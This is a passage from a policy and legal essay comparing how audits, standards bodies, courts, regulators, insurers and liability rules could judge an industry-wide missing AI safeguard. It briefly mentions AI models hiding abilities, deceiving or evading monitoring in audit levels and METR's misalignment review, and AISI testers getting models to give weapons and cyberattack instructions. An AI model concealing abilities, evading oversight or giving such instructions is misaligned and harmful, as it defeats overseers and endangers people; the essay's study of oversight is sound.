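| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
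| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions even if it is trying to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1 the auditor mostly has to trust what the company says. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first audits at this level. This was presumably the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which dealt with the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels not yet feasible and guessed that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027.

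Their rough cost estimates run from $300,000 for a small AAL-1 audit to several million dollars a year for AAL-3 or AAL-4. A developer could therefore buy the most thorough audit for about 1% or 2% of the cost of the unadopted safeguard.

A higher assurance level makes the auditor more certain of the conclusion but does not change the criteria. An AAL-4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a developer follows its own policy exactly, and the auditor would give a clean opinion even if the policy were inadequate. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors judge a company by its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. Of these, only the regulations come from outside the industry. The regulations in California and New York do not require the safeguard, and under the EU's AI Act an auditor would have to decide how much mitigation is enough.

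To address this difficulty, the proposal calls for a meaningful set of standards to audit against and would let auditors define their own criteria instead of accepting the company's. An auditor could then include the unadopted safeguard. The developer would reply, with some justification, that this was one auditor's opinion and that another might have left the safeguard out. The criterion would carry much more weight if a body that all auditors recognised had already set it.

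### METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the company's models up to 15 July. One part deals with misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developer did not intend. Its argument rests on a series of claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

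Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but had no separate records to check it against.

METR had far more internal data when it reviewed the section on automated research, which covers the risk that AI systems will take over the work of improving AI and speed it up dangerously. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the company had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold by then. These conclusions are consistent, because a warning threshold is only useful if a company reaches it while the risk is still low.

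*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how Anthropic's July policy defines dramatic acceleration. The definition is met if Anthropic observes or expects capability gains in its models at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the cause is plausibly AI's own work rather than, say, faster growth in computing power.

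METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast by October as before. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's range ran from about 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is in the middle of that range, so the estimate alone was not enough to determine whether Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it had. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. They all applied the same written test but could still disagree because the quantity is hard to measure.

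In May, METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February report and agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low, but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but later tests of the model persuaded it.

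Even so, Anthropic wrote the threshold that METR applied, and the August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to Anthropic's policy. "Low" is also a weak criterion. A careful reviewer could agree that a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe is low, even though the unadopted safeguard would be well worth its cost. The reviewer would need a criterion for how low the risk has to be in order to reach an adverse conclusion.

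An outside assessor can examine several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risks from AI agents working inside their own companies. An assessor in that position could notice if all four lacked the same protection. To find that the industry falls short, it would also need a requirement that companies have that protection.

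### How standards bodies write criteria

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, one for each country. They have run a joint committee on AI since 2017. Each country sends experts to it. Many of them work for companies with a stake in the result, and the others include academics, officials and a few consumer representatives. The experts' employers usually pay for their time and travel, which favours large companies.

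A draft goes through several rounds of comments and votes. Before the main vote, the committee tries to reach consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition on important matters from any significant interest. Consensus doesn't have to be unanimous, so no company has a veto. But a large group of companies that keeps objecting can hold up a clause for a long time, and the easiest way to satisfy them is to soften the clause. At the main vote, the draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and no more than a quarter of all the votes may be against it. The process usually takes about three years, during which a frontier developer may release several generations of models.

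The European bodies CEN and CENELEC work in a similar way, but the law gives their standards more force. As Hurwitz and Lu note, a company that follows a standard formally adopted under the AI Act is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. In 2023 the European Commission asked the two bodies for standards on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The request did not cover frontier models as such, for which the EU relies on its code of practice. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in *Bias baked in* (2025) that more than half of the 143 members of the European AI committee worked for companies or consultancies.

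NIST, an American agency, asks for comments on its documents but writes them itself and doesn't put them to a vote. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, took 18 months to develop and drew about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations. NIST could have rejected every comment, though it perhaps had less reason to because the framework is voluntary.

### A management process or a level of safety

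ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assess its risks, decide how to treat them, assign responsibility, audit itself and keep improving. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must explain which ones it uses and why it leaves out the rest. But the company sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. NIST's framework is organised around four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and it also leaves that decision to the company, stating explicitly that it does not prescribe risk tolerance.

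A developer that had not adopted the safeguard could therefore still get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If its risk assessment recorded a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe and its managers formally accepted that risk, an auditor would find the process in order. The standard might still do some good, since a developer that has to write down its reasons may find them less convincing than it expected. A court or regulator could also read those reasons later.

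Standards in other fields do set levels of safety. IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in places such as chemical plants, has four levels, each defined by how often a protective function may fail dangerously. For functions in continuous use, the second level allows a chance of dangerous failure between one in ten million and one in a million per hour, and the third allows a tenth of that.

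Suppose a standard applied the same figures to an AI developer's yearly chance of catastrophe. A year has 8,760 hours, so the two figures in the example convert as follows:

- without the safeguard: 0.001 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 1.1 in ten million per hour
- with the safeguard: 0.0005 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 0.6 in ten million per hour.

The safeguard would move a developer from the second level to the third. If the standard required the third level, every developer would fail today, regardless of its own policy or what its competitors do.

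An auditor could not apply that standard in practice, because nobody can measure a developer's yearly risk to within a factor of two. IEC 61508 has a milder version of the same problem. The failure rates it uses come from records of how often components break down. Software has no comparable records, so the standard mostly prescribes methods for writing and testing it. This is a fair defence of process standards for AI, since a standard has to require something an auditor can see when nobody can measure the outcome.

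Standards could require particular precautions as well as good management. For example, a standard could mandate a safeguard that no developer has adopted. An auditor would then only have to check whether it was in place and working, and every developer would get an adverse opinion under the same clause. But a named precaution can go out of date, and if drafting takes three years, that might happen before the standard is published.

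### Whether consensus can run ahead of practice

Many people doubt that a standards committee would write such a clause. Hurwitz and Lu explain that a standard may describe what an industry does or prescribe something else, and that standards usually become legally important late in a technology's life, often by formalising best practice. If a standard needs the agreement of the companies that would bear its cost, they will tend to agree on what they already do.

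The history of American table saws supports the doubters. Around 2000, the inventor Stephen Gass developed a brake that stops the blade within a few thousandths of a second of touching skin. The major manufacturers did not license it, and the industry's voluntary safety standard did not require it. Gass and his partners started a company, SawStop, and sold saws with the brake. The manufacturers had arguments against adopting it, including its cost and Gass's patents. But anyone who thought the whole industry's saws were too dangerous could not use the standard to make that case.

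Standards can also come before both the harm they guard against and industry adoption, as NIST's work on encryption shows. In 2016 NIST invited cryptographers to submit methods that could withstand a quantum computer, and it took nearly eight years to publish the first three standards, in August 2024. Even then, nobody had a quantum computer able to break ordinary encryption, and few products used the new methods.

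The boards that changed the rules on leases also went beyond existing practice, and like NIST they could decide without the agreement of the companies affected. The American accounting board has seven full-time members, who have to give up their previous jobs. The objection is therefore strong against standards that companies write by consensus, but much weaker against standards from a board or agency that consults companies and then decides independently.

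Standards set by consensus can still raise an industry's level of care when one company has already taken a precaution, because that company gains if its rivals have to pay for it too. An unusual precaution at one frontier developer may become a requirement for all of them in this way. Developers don't have the same incentive to propose a safeguard that none of them has adopted, because whoever proposed it would have to start paying for it too.

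Competition law makes such a proposal more awkward. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. The suit may well fail, because public support for the same idea is weak evidence of an agreement. But it gives company lawyers a reason to worry about any meeting where rivals discuss what safety measures they should all take.

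Safety is not an automatic defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. Standards bodies receive more lenient treatment under a 2004 statute, which requires courts to weigh the benefits of their work against any harm to competition and spares those that have registered with the government from triple damages. These protections do not cover the companies that take part in the work.

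Companies can also face antitrust suits for keeping a product out of a standard. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with new members to vote against allowing plastic conduit in buildings. They won by 394 votes to 390, but in 1988 the Supreme Court held that they were not immune from an antitrust suit. SawStop later sued the big saw makers for allegedly agreeing to boycott its brake. A federal appeals court revived part of the case in 2015, but SawStop never won.

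Frontier developers therefore take some legal risk if they agree privately on a safeguard or agree to resist one. They would be safer arguing for or against a safeguard in an open committee that includes people from outside the industry. If a government agency wrote the requirement, the developers would not need to agree on anything.

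## Which institution knows enough to judge

A government agency could require a safeguard without the developers' agreement, but it would first need to know that the safeguard was worth requiring. A court, an insurer or an auditor would need to know this too. That means knowing how likely and severe the harm is, what developers actually do inside their companies, and what better safeguard is feasible.

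When one company is more careless than the rest, its competitors' practices show that a precaution is feasible, as other landlords' use of safety glass did in Vincent Trimarco's case. They also show roughly what the precaution costs and whether it works. Someone who objects to a whole industry's safeguards has no such example, so feasibility is the hardest part of an industry-wide finding to establish.

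A judge could overestimate the danger considerably and still be right to require the unadopted safeguard. If the yearly chance of catastrophe were 0.03% instead of 0.1%, halving it would still prevent $300 million of expected harm, which is what the safeguard costs. It is harder to establish how well the safeguard works, because several institutions already study the danger but nobody has any experience with the safeguard. It might not work at all. Someone has to find evidence for it outside the industry's ordinary practice, perhaps in a developer's own files or an outsider's experiment.

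### Courts: borrowed experts and compelled disclosure

Courts get their technical knowledge from expert witnesses, whom each side hires. In American federal courts, the judge first decides whether the jury may hear them. Many courts used to admit testimony based on a scientific method only if experts in the field generally accepted the method. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to ask whether the method was reliable. They may consider whether it has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it gives wrong answers, whether there are standards for using it, and how widely experts accept it. In 1999 the court extended this approach to engineers and other technical experts.

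*Daubert* helps a plaintiff whose idea is unfamiliar, because general acceptance is now only one consideration. New York's state courts, however, still require it for new scientific methods. Even under *Daubert*, an expert can't just assert that the safeguard would have worked. In *Watkins v. Telsmith* (1997), a case about a worker killed by a collapsing gravel conveyor, a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of testimony from an engineer who had proposed safer designs without testing them.

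The plaintiff's expert could test the safeguard, since federal procedure allows each side to inspect and test things the other side holds. If the expert tried the same 1,000 attacks on the developer's model with and without the safeguard, and 200 succeeded without it but 100 succeeded with it, a judge would probably let the jury hear this. The expert might then want to make the much bigger claim that the safeguard would have halved the yearly chance of catastrophe. The Supreme Court held in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide.

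Judges may not apply these tests well. When Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 American state judges for a study published in 2001, only about 4% showed a clear understanding of what an error rate is. Judges have had more training since then, but frontier AI is harder than most of the science they see.

A federal judge can appoint a neutral expert, which can help when each side's witnesses have reason to favour whoever pays them. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was overseeing thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants, appointed four scientists to review the evidence on whether the implants caused disease. Two years later they reported that they had found no convincing evidence that the implants did. A similar panel could test a safeguard that an AI company had not adopted, but judges rarely use this power. In a Federal Judicial Center survey published in 1993, about four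 in five federal judges said they had never appointed an expert.

Courts are much better at finding out what a company does. In an American lawsuit each side must hand over relevant documents, and witnesses answer questions under oath before the trial. A company can turn down an auditor's request, but if it destroys evidence in a lawsuit, a judge may fine it or tell the jury to assume the evidence was damaging. Frontier developers have already had to disclose a lot this way. In November 2025 a judge in the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026.

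A company's files can also show what was feasible. *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981) concerned a Ford Pinto that burst into flames when another car hit it from behind, badly burning a 13-year-old passenger. Evidence from inside Ford showed that the company's crash tests had revealed the fuel tank's weakness and that several possible improvements would have cost less than $10 a car. The plaintiff did not need to point to another carmaker's design because Ford had already priced the alternatives. If a frontier developer's engineers had proposed the unadopted safeguard, estimated its cost and been overruled, their memo would probably be a plaintiff's best evidence.

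If nobody at the company considered the safeguard, there will be no memo about it. The company can also withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, which gives it a reason to run sensitive safety discussions through them. Judges often order the parties to keep disclosed documents secret, so what one court learns may not reach the next. Most of continental Europe has no disclosure rules as broad as America's.

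### Regulators: who can test the models

Regulators can employ their own experts and test models before anyone has sued. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has probably gone furthest, although it advises the government and has no power to regulate. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding and access to leading models before their release. At the end of 2025, it said it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

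*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that the lab's testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they examined. They got models to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons and to plan and carry out cyberattacks. This is strong evidence that every developer's safeguards can fail, which a ranking of developers could not have shown. It doesn't establish that anyone could have done better, since a determined expert might break through the best protection possible today.

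AISI has also started to study the safeguards themselves. In October 2026 it reported on removing the most dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models. This filtering was effective and selective, but its effects did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, or further training. These are specialised biology models, so the result may not carry over to a frontier developer's general-purpose ones. Still, this kind of experiment can replace a competitor's example, because an outsider tried a precaution and measured its effect.

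The EU's AI Office has much stronger legal powers but fewer people to use them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began. A few days later, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (ABC News, 2026) reported that 38 additional people would monitor AI companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the office's AI safety unit had only about 40 people in September and was still building the technical knowledge it needed. The three figures may well describe much the same team. The office sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies, so it has little more than one safety specialist for each.

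So far the AI Office knows mostly what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders in which campaigners and researchers complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, what they had changed in response, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. These are good questions, but the answers will come from the companies themselves. The office may also interview employees, and it has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

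Some of what the AI Office needs to know may not appear in any document. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices. If developers had to record the precautions they considered and rejected, an official could ask all of them why they had rejected the same safeguard.

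The American counterpart is the weakest of the three. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and no longer publishes its research. Its yearly allocation is $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the American figure at about $15 million by including a government loan, and estimates that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. It also notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

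CAISI still knows more than its budget suggests. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers could see how dangerous a model would be if its protections failed. Testers can also work in classified settings, with intelligence that courts, insurers and private auditors would not normally see. But these tests depend on voluntary agreements, and they measure the danger better than they measure the alternatives.

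An underfunded agency may give false reassurance as well as test fewer models. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's warning that low-budget tests may underestimate what models can do in cyberattacks, because the results depend on how much computing power the testers use. The think tank IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration has asked of it, and warns that much of what is known about frontier capabilities stays secret inside competing companies.

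More money would not solve every problem. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that there is no accepted way to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system, and that the government lacks the model access, methods and talent that frontier evaluation requires. Her claim about access seems too harsh, given CAISI's agreements, but she is right that the agency can't yet estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

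Regulators have sometimes judged correctly that an industry could do better before any company had done so. In 1974, after workers exposed to vinyl chloride had died of a rare liver cancer, the American workplace safety agency cut the permitted exposure from 500 parts per million to 1. Manufacturers said they couldn't meet the new limit, and the agency admitted that some might struggle. A federal appeals court upheld the rule, and most plants complied within a couple of years. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment later found that the industry had spent about a quarter of the $1 billion one forecast had predicted. The agency had an advantage that AI regulators lack, because vinyl chloride in the air is easy to measure. An AI regulator can measure how often attacks on a model succeed, but that rate is only loosely related to the chance of a catastrophe.

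### Insurers: what cyber insurance taught them

Nobody has yet studied how well insurers judge frontier developers' safeguards. The closest comparison is cyber insurance, which pays for losses from hacking and data breaches. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that cyber insurers have done little to make their customers more secure, and that insurers would probably do no better with AI.

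Earlier research on underwriters, the people who decide what an insurer will cover and at what price, supports them. In 2019, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues at the RAND Corporation published a study of more than 200 cyber policies that insurers had filed with American states. The application forms asked more about how much sensitive data a firm held than about how it protected the data. Some insurers charged everyone a flat rate. Others admitted that they had too few past claims and had borrowed figures from other kinds of insurance or looked at competitors' prices. An insurer that sets prices by watching its competitors has the same problem as a developer that chooses safeguards by watching other developers.

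Underwriters should learn from each claim, but lawyers often make this harder. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with cyber incidents, including insurers, lawyers and technical investigators. They found that lawyers often take charge after a breach and discourage investigators from writing reports, because a plaintiff might obtain them in court. The insurer may then pay the claim without learning which precaution failed. The disclosure rules that keep courts well informed can therefore reduce what everyone else learns.

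Insurers seem to have improved since then. After ransomware caused heavy losses around 2020, they began asking much more detailed questions about security. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared customers' answers with their later claims. Firms that had "hardened" their systems, for example by switching off features they didn't need, were less than a fifth as likely to have had a cyber incident. Those firms may also have been more careful in other ways, so hardening may not explain the whole difference. Still, the study suggests that an insurer with thousands of customers and many claims can start to tell good security from bad.

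Even an AI insurer that did everything cyber insurers do well would know very little about whether a safeguard worked if none of its customers had adopted it. Marsh McLennan compared firms that had hardened their systems with firms that hadn't, but an AI insurer could not make that comparison among developers who all lack the same safeguard. It would also have only a handful of customers and, with luck, no catastrophic claims to learn from.

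Trout is more hopeful about insurers, citing case studies of how they have priced nuclear accidents, pandemics, terrorism and cyberattacks. Insurers have offered cover without a record of past losses. In 1957 American insurers agreed to provide up to $60 million of liability cover for a nuclear reactor, when the country had almost no experience of commercial nuclear power. After the attacks of September 2001, specialist firms built models of terrorism risk by asking security experts which targets and weapons terrorists were likely to choose.

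These precedents show that insurers can set a price without decades of claims. They are less useful for judging whether the price was right, because such losses are so rare that a bad estimate can go unnoticed for decades. In both cases the government also committed to cover the largest losses, so insurers did not need to estimate the worst outcomes accurately.

The nuclear example suggests how an insurer could judge a new precaution. Engineers can work out how a reactor's pumps, valves and backup power might fail together, and estimate how much an extra pump would help even if no plant has one. An AI insurer would need a similar model of how safeguards fail. Nobody has a reliable one, and to build one, an insurer would have to hire from the same small group of specialists as AISI and the developers.

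### Auditors: a close view of one company

An auditor with deep access could learn almost as much about a developer's conduct as a court could, and could learn it while the developer could still change that conduct. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a model works internally, how the company trained it, how the company allocates computing power, and what managers decided about safety. A few members of the audit team could read very sensitive material on the company's premises, or an AI system could summarise it for them.

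Such an auditor could discover that engineers had proposed the safeguard and managers had rejected it. The auditor would then have the same kind of evidence the jury had against Ford, but no one would have to be hurt first. However, the auditor would have to look for precautions the company never promised, and an auditor who only checks whether the company keeps its promises has little reason to do that.

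Few audits come close to this. Brundage and colleagues say that when developers give outsiders access to private information, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. METR, for instance, had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when it reviewed the section on misalignment. Khan similarly objects that the yearly audits OpenAI proposed in June 2026 would test whether a company follows its own safety framework, but not whether its public report is complete or whether it was right to black out certain passages.

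An audit can go out of date quickly because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding automatically once an important assumption no longer holds.

Confidentiality would limit what an auditor could do about a gap that all its clients share, because one client's private research on a safeguard would be valuable to its competitors. If none of the clients had tried the safeguard, inspecting them all would not show whether it worked. The auditor would have to run an experiment, as AISI did with data filtering, and few audit contracts are likely to pay for that.

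### Ranking the four

| Rank | How likely and severe the harm is | What developers do | What better safeguard was feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regulators | Courts | Regulators |
| 2 | Auditors | Auditors | Courts |
| 3 | Insurers | Regulators | Auditors |
| 4 | Courts | Insurers | Insurers |

Regulators know the most about the danger because they can test many companies' models and combine the results with secret intelligence. Courts know the least because they depend on other people's estimates and judge them with hindsight. The differences in knowledge are small, since nobody can estimate the yearly chance of catastrophe with any confidence.

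Courts in the United States are clearly the best placed to learn what developers do, because they can compel disclosure. Regulators would be better placed than they are now if the AI Office used its powers to inspect models and interview staff on a large scale. It has not announced a completed evaluation of a frontier model under Article 92, so we can only guess how well it would do this.

The feasibility ranking is the least certain, and it depends heavily on counting AISI as a regulator. Without AISI, courts would probably rank first, because they can obtain proposals that a developer rejected and hear experts on both sides. But no court appears to have heard expert evidence about a safeguard against catastrophic AI harm, so this assessment of courts is based on cases about cars and conveyors. Insurers rank last based on studies of cyber insurance, but a specialist insurer with its own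 engineers could do better than those studies suggest.

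## Whether the judgment comes before or after the catastrophe

Regulators, auditors and insurers can judge a developer's safeguards before they fail (ex ante). Courts mostly judge them after the harm (ex post), when nobody can undo it. A court can still help prevent a catastrophe if developers fear its judgment enough to take more care beforehand. How much they fear it depends largely on how much they expect to pay.

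### Liability and regulation compared

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) names four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a danger better: who knows more about the danger, whether those who cause harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run.

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to whoever creates the danger, so it works well when that person understands the danger best. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives the example of someone who cuts down a tree that may hit a neighbour's garage. No official could know as much about the tree as its owner, who can probably pay for a garage, and the neighbour will know whom to sue. Nuclear accidents are different, because the damage could far exceed what the company owns.

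Developers of frontier AI know more about their models than any regulator does, which favours liability after the harm over regulation before it. But a catastrophe could cost more than a developer owns, and victims might struggle to trace it to a particular model, which favours regulation. Liability may also erode developers' advantage in knowledge. Ramakrishnan warns that fear of lawsuits discourages them from investigating and disclosing new risks, although everyone else relies on them to do so.

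Liability is cheaper to run than regulation because courts spend nothing until someone is hurt. Shavell (2012) develops this point for negligence in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. If five developers each ran a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe, one would reach the courts about once in 200 years, while a regulator needs staff every year. But the UK's AISI costs £66 million a year, and the unadopted safeguard would prevent $1 billion of expected harm a year at a single developer, so the cost of a regulator is a weak reason to rely on courts.

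Shavell's model shows why using both regulation and liability is often best. A regulator that can't tell how dangerous each firm is has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. If the firms also face liability, the more dangerous ones will do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can lower the shared standard to suit the rest.

In his numerical example, an accident would do between $10,000 and $100,000 of damage, depending on the firm. If victims could not sue, the regulator should make every firm spend $86.12 on care. If each firm has $80,000 and victims sue 90% of the time, the best minimum falls to $70, and most firms spend more than that anyway. If each firm has only $60,000 and victims sue half the time, liability is too weak to make any firm exceed the minimum, so the regulator should require $86.12 again. A developer that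 could cause $2 trillion of harm but has much less than that to lose may be in a similar position.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a reason to use both liability and regulation even when firms can pay and victims always sue. Under negligence law, a firm has to guess how much care a court will demand. An earlier draft, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), shows that whether the firm takes too much or too little care depends on how uncertain it is. A firm that is nearly sure of the standard will take slightly too much, because a little extra care makes it almost certain to escape liability. If the firm has very little idea what the court will demand, it will take too little, because extra care hardly changes its chances of escaping liability.

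The draft's example of great uncertainty was genetic engineering, then a new technology, and frontier AI is at least as good an example. A developer without the safeguard can't know whether a judge would follow Learned Hand, who was willing to fault a whole industry, or Mr Justice Mustill, who was reluctant to blame one firm for doing what the others did. A legal minimum helps because the developer knows that no court will accept less. Kolstad and colleagues find that this minimum should be lower than the ideal level of care, because liability will push firms somewhat above it. They suggest using regulation alone when a lawsuit has no chance of succeeding, as may happen with a harm so new that people only suspect it could be catastrophic.

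### What a developer stands to lose

Shavell's formula makes it possible to work out whether liability alone would lead a developer to adopt the safeguard. A firm chooses its precautions to minimise

x + p × q × min(h, y)

where x is what the precautions cost, p is the probability of an accident, q is the chance that the victims sue and win, h is the harm and y is everything the firm has to lose. The term min(h, y) means the smaller of the two, because a court can't collect more than the firm has.

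Suppose the developer has $100 billion at stake and victims always win. Without the safeguard, it expects to pay 0.1% of $100 billion, or $100 million a year. With the safeguard, it expects to pay $50 million in damages and $300 million for the safeguard. It would be spending $300 million to save $50 million, so it declines, even though the safeguard would prevent $1 billion of expected harm.

A valuation of $100 billion is now low for a leading developer. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June, and the company went public in November at $1.5 trillion.

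| At stake | Yearly saving if victims always win | Yearly saving if they win half the time |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $50 million | $25 million |
| $965 billion | about $480 million | about $240 million |
| $1.5 trillion | $750 million | $375 million |

At the June value, the developer would adopt the safeguard if it expected to lose every lawsuit, but not if it expected to lose only half. At the November value, it would adopt the safeguard if it expected to lose at least 40% of them. Five months of rising share prices would therefore have reversed the decision of a developer that expected to lose half, even though neither the danger nor the law had changed.

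This calculation assumes strict liability. Under negligence, adopting the safeguard might remove the developer's liability entirely, which would double the savings in the table. A developer worth $965 billion would then adopt it even if victims won only half the time. But they might win much less often, since statistics alone would narrowly fail to prove causation. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they think "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability is unfair.

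A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court could award, which gives it too little reason to avoid them. The table supports Trout's conclusion that this is not the main problem, at least for the largest developers. A developer worth $1.5 trillion could not cover a $2 trillion catastrophe, but it has enough to lose that the safeguard is worth buying. The safeguard would save a developer worth $10 billion at most $5 million a year, so liability would give that developer little reason to buy it.

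A company may lose its value in the catastrophe, before a court rules, because investors would expect far lower profits from a company that had just caused a disaster. If Anthropic lost 80% of its $1.5 trillion value before the verdict, a court could collect at most $300 billion, and the safeguard would save only $150 million a year in expected damages.

But the shareholders would already have lost the other $1.2 trillion, and halving the chance of that loss is worth another $600 million a year to them. A developer that understood this would adopt the safeguard without any threat from the courts. If it still declined, the likely reasons would be overconfidence or fear of falling behind its rivals. Trout thinks these are the bigger problems. Larger damages would do little to fix either.

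Benjamin Gil Friedman proposes on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) that when a developer can't pay all the damages it owes, the other developers should pay the rest. Each would contribute in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from figures such as its computing power and its revenue from AI. This would make more money available to victims and give developers a reason to worry about each other's safeguards. But a developer that adopted a safeguard would still owe the same share, because its computing power and revenue would be unchanged. To reward the safeguard, someone would have to judge how well it worked and add that to the formula.

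### Punitive damages for a near miss

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger harm the developer risked. He explains the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, where he says the aim is to make developers expect to pay roughly the cost of the harm they expect to cause.

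Weil starts from the premise that developers and their customers get most of the benefits of AI while strangers bear most of the risk. He argues that if developers had to pay for the harm, they would look for the best precautions themselves, and no official would need to know what those were. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he concedes that liability won't produce enough safety research, because rivals can use the results for free, and that it can't easily reach harms such as election interference.

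The next premise is that most of the expected harm would come from disasters for which nobody could collect full compensation. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil says these include human extinction, the collapse of the legal system, and accidents that would bankrupt the company and exhaust its insurance. Ordinary damages give developers too little reason to prevent such disasters.

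Courts therefore have to charge for the catastrophic risk through damages for smaller accidents, which they can do only if such accidents happen. Suppose the weakness that the safeguard addresses also causes a smaller accident every five years on average. The developer creates $2 billion of expected catastrophic harm a year, so a court would charge it $10 billion in punitive damages for each smaller accident. If the safeguard halved the number of these accidents too, it would save the developer an average of $1 billion a year, and even a developer worth $100 billion would have good reason to adopt it.

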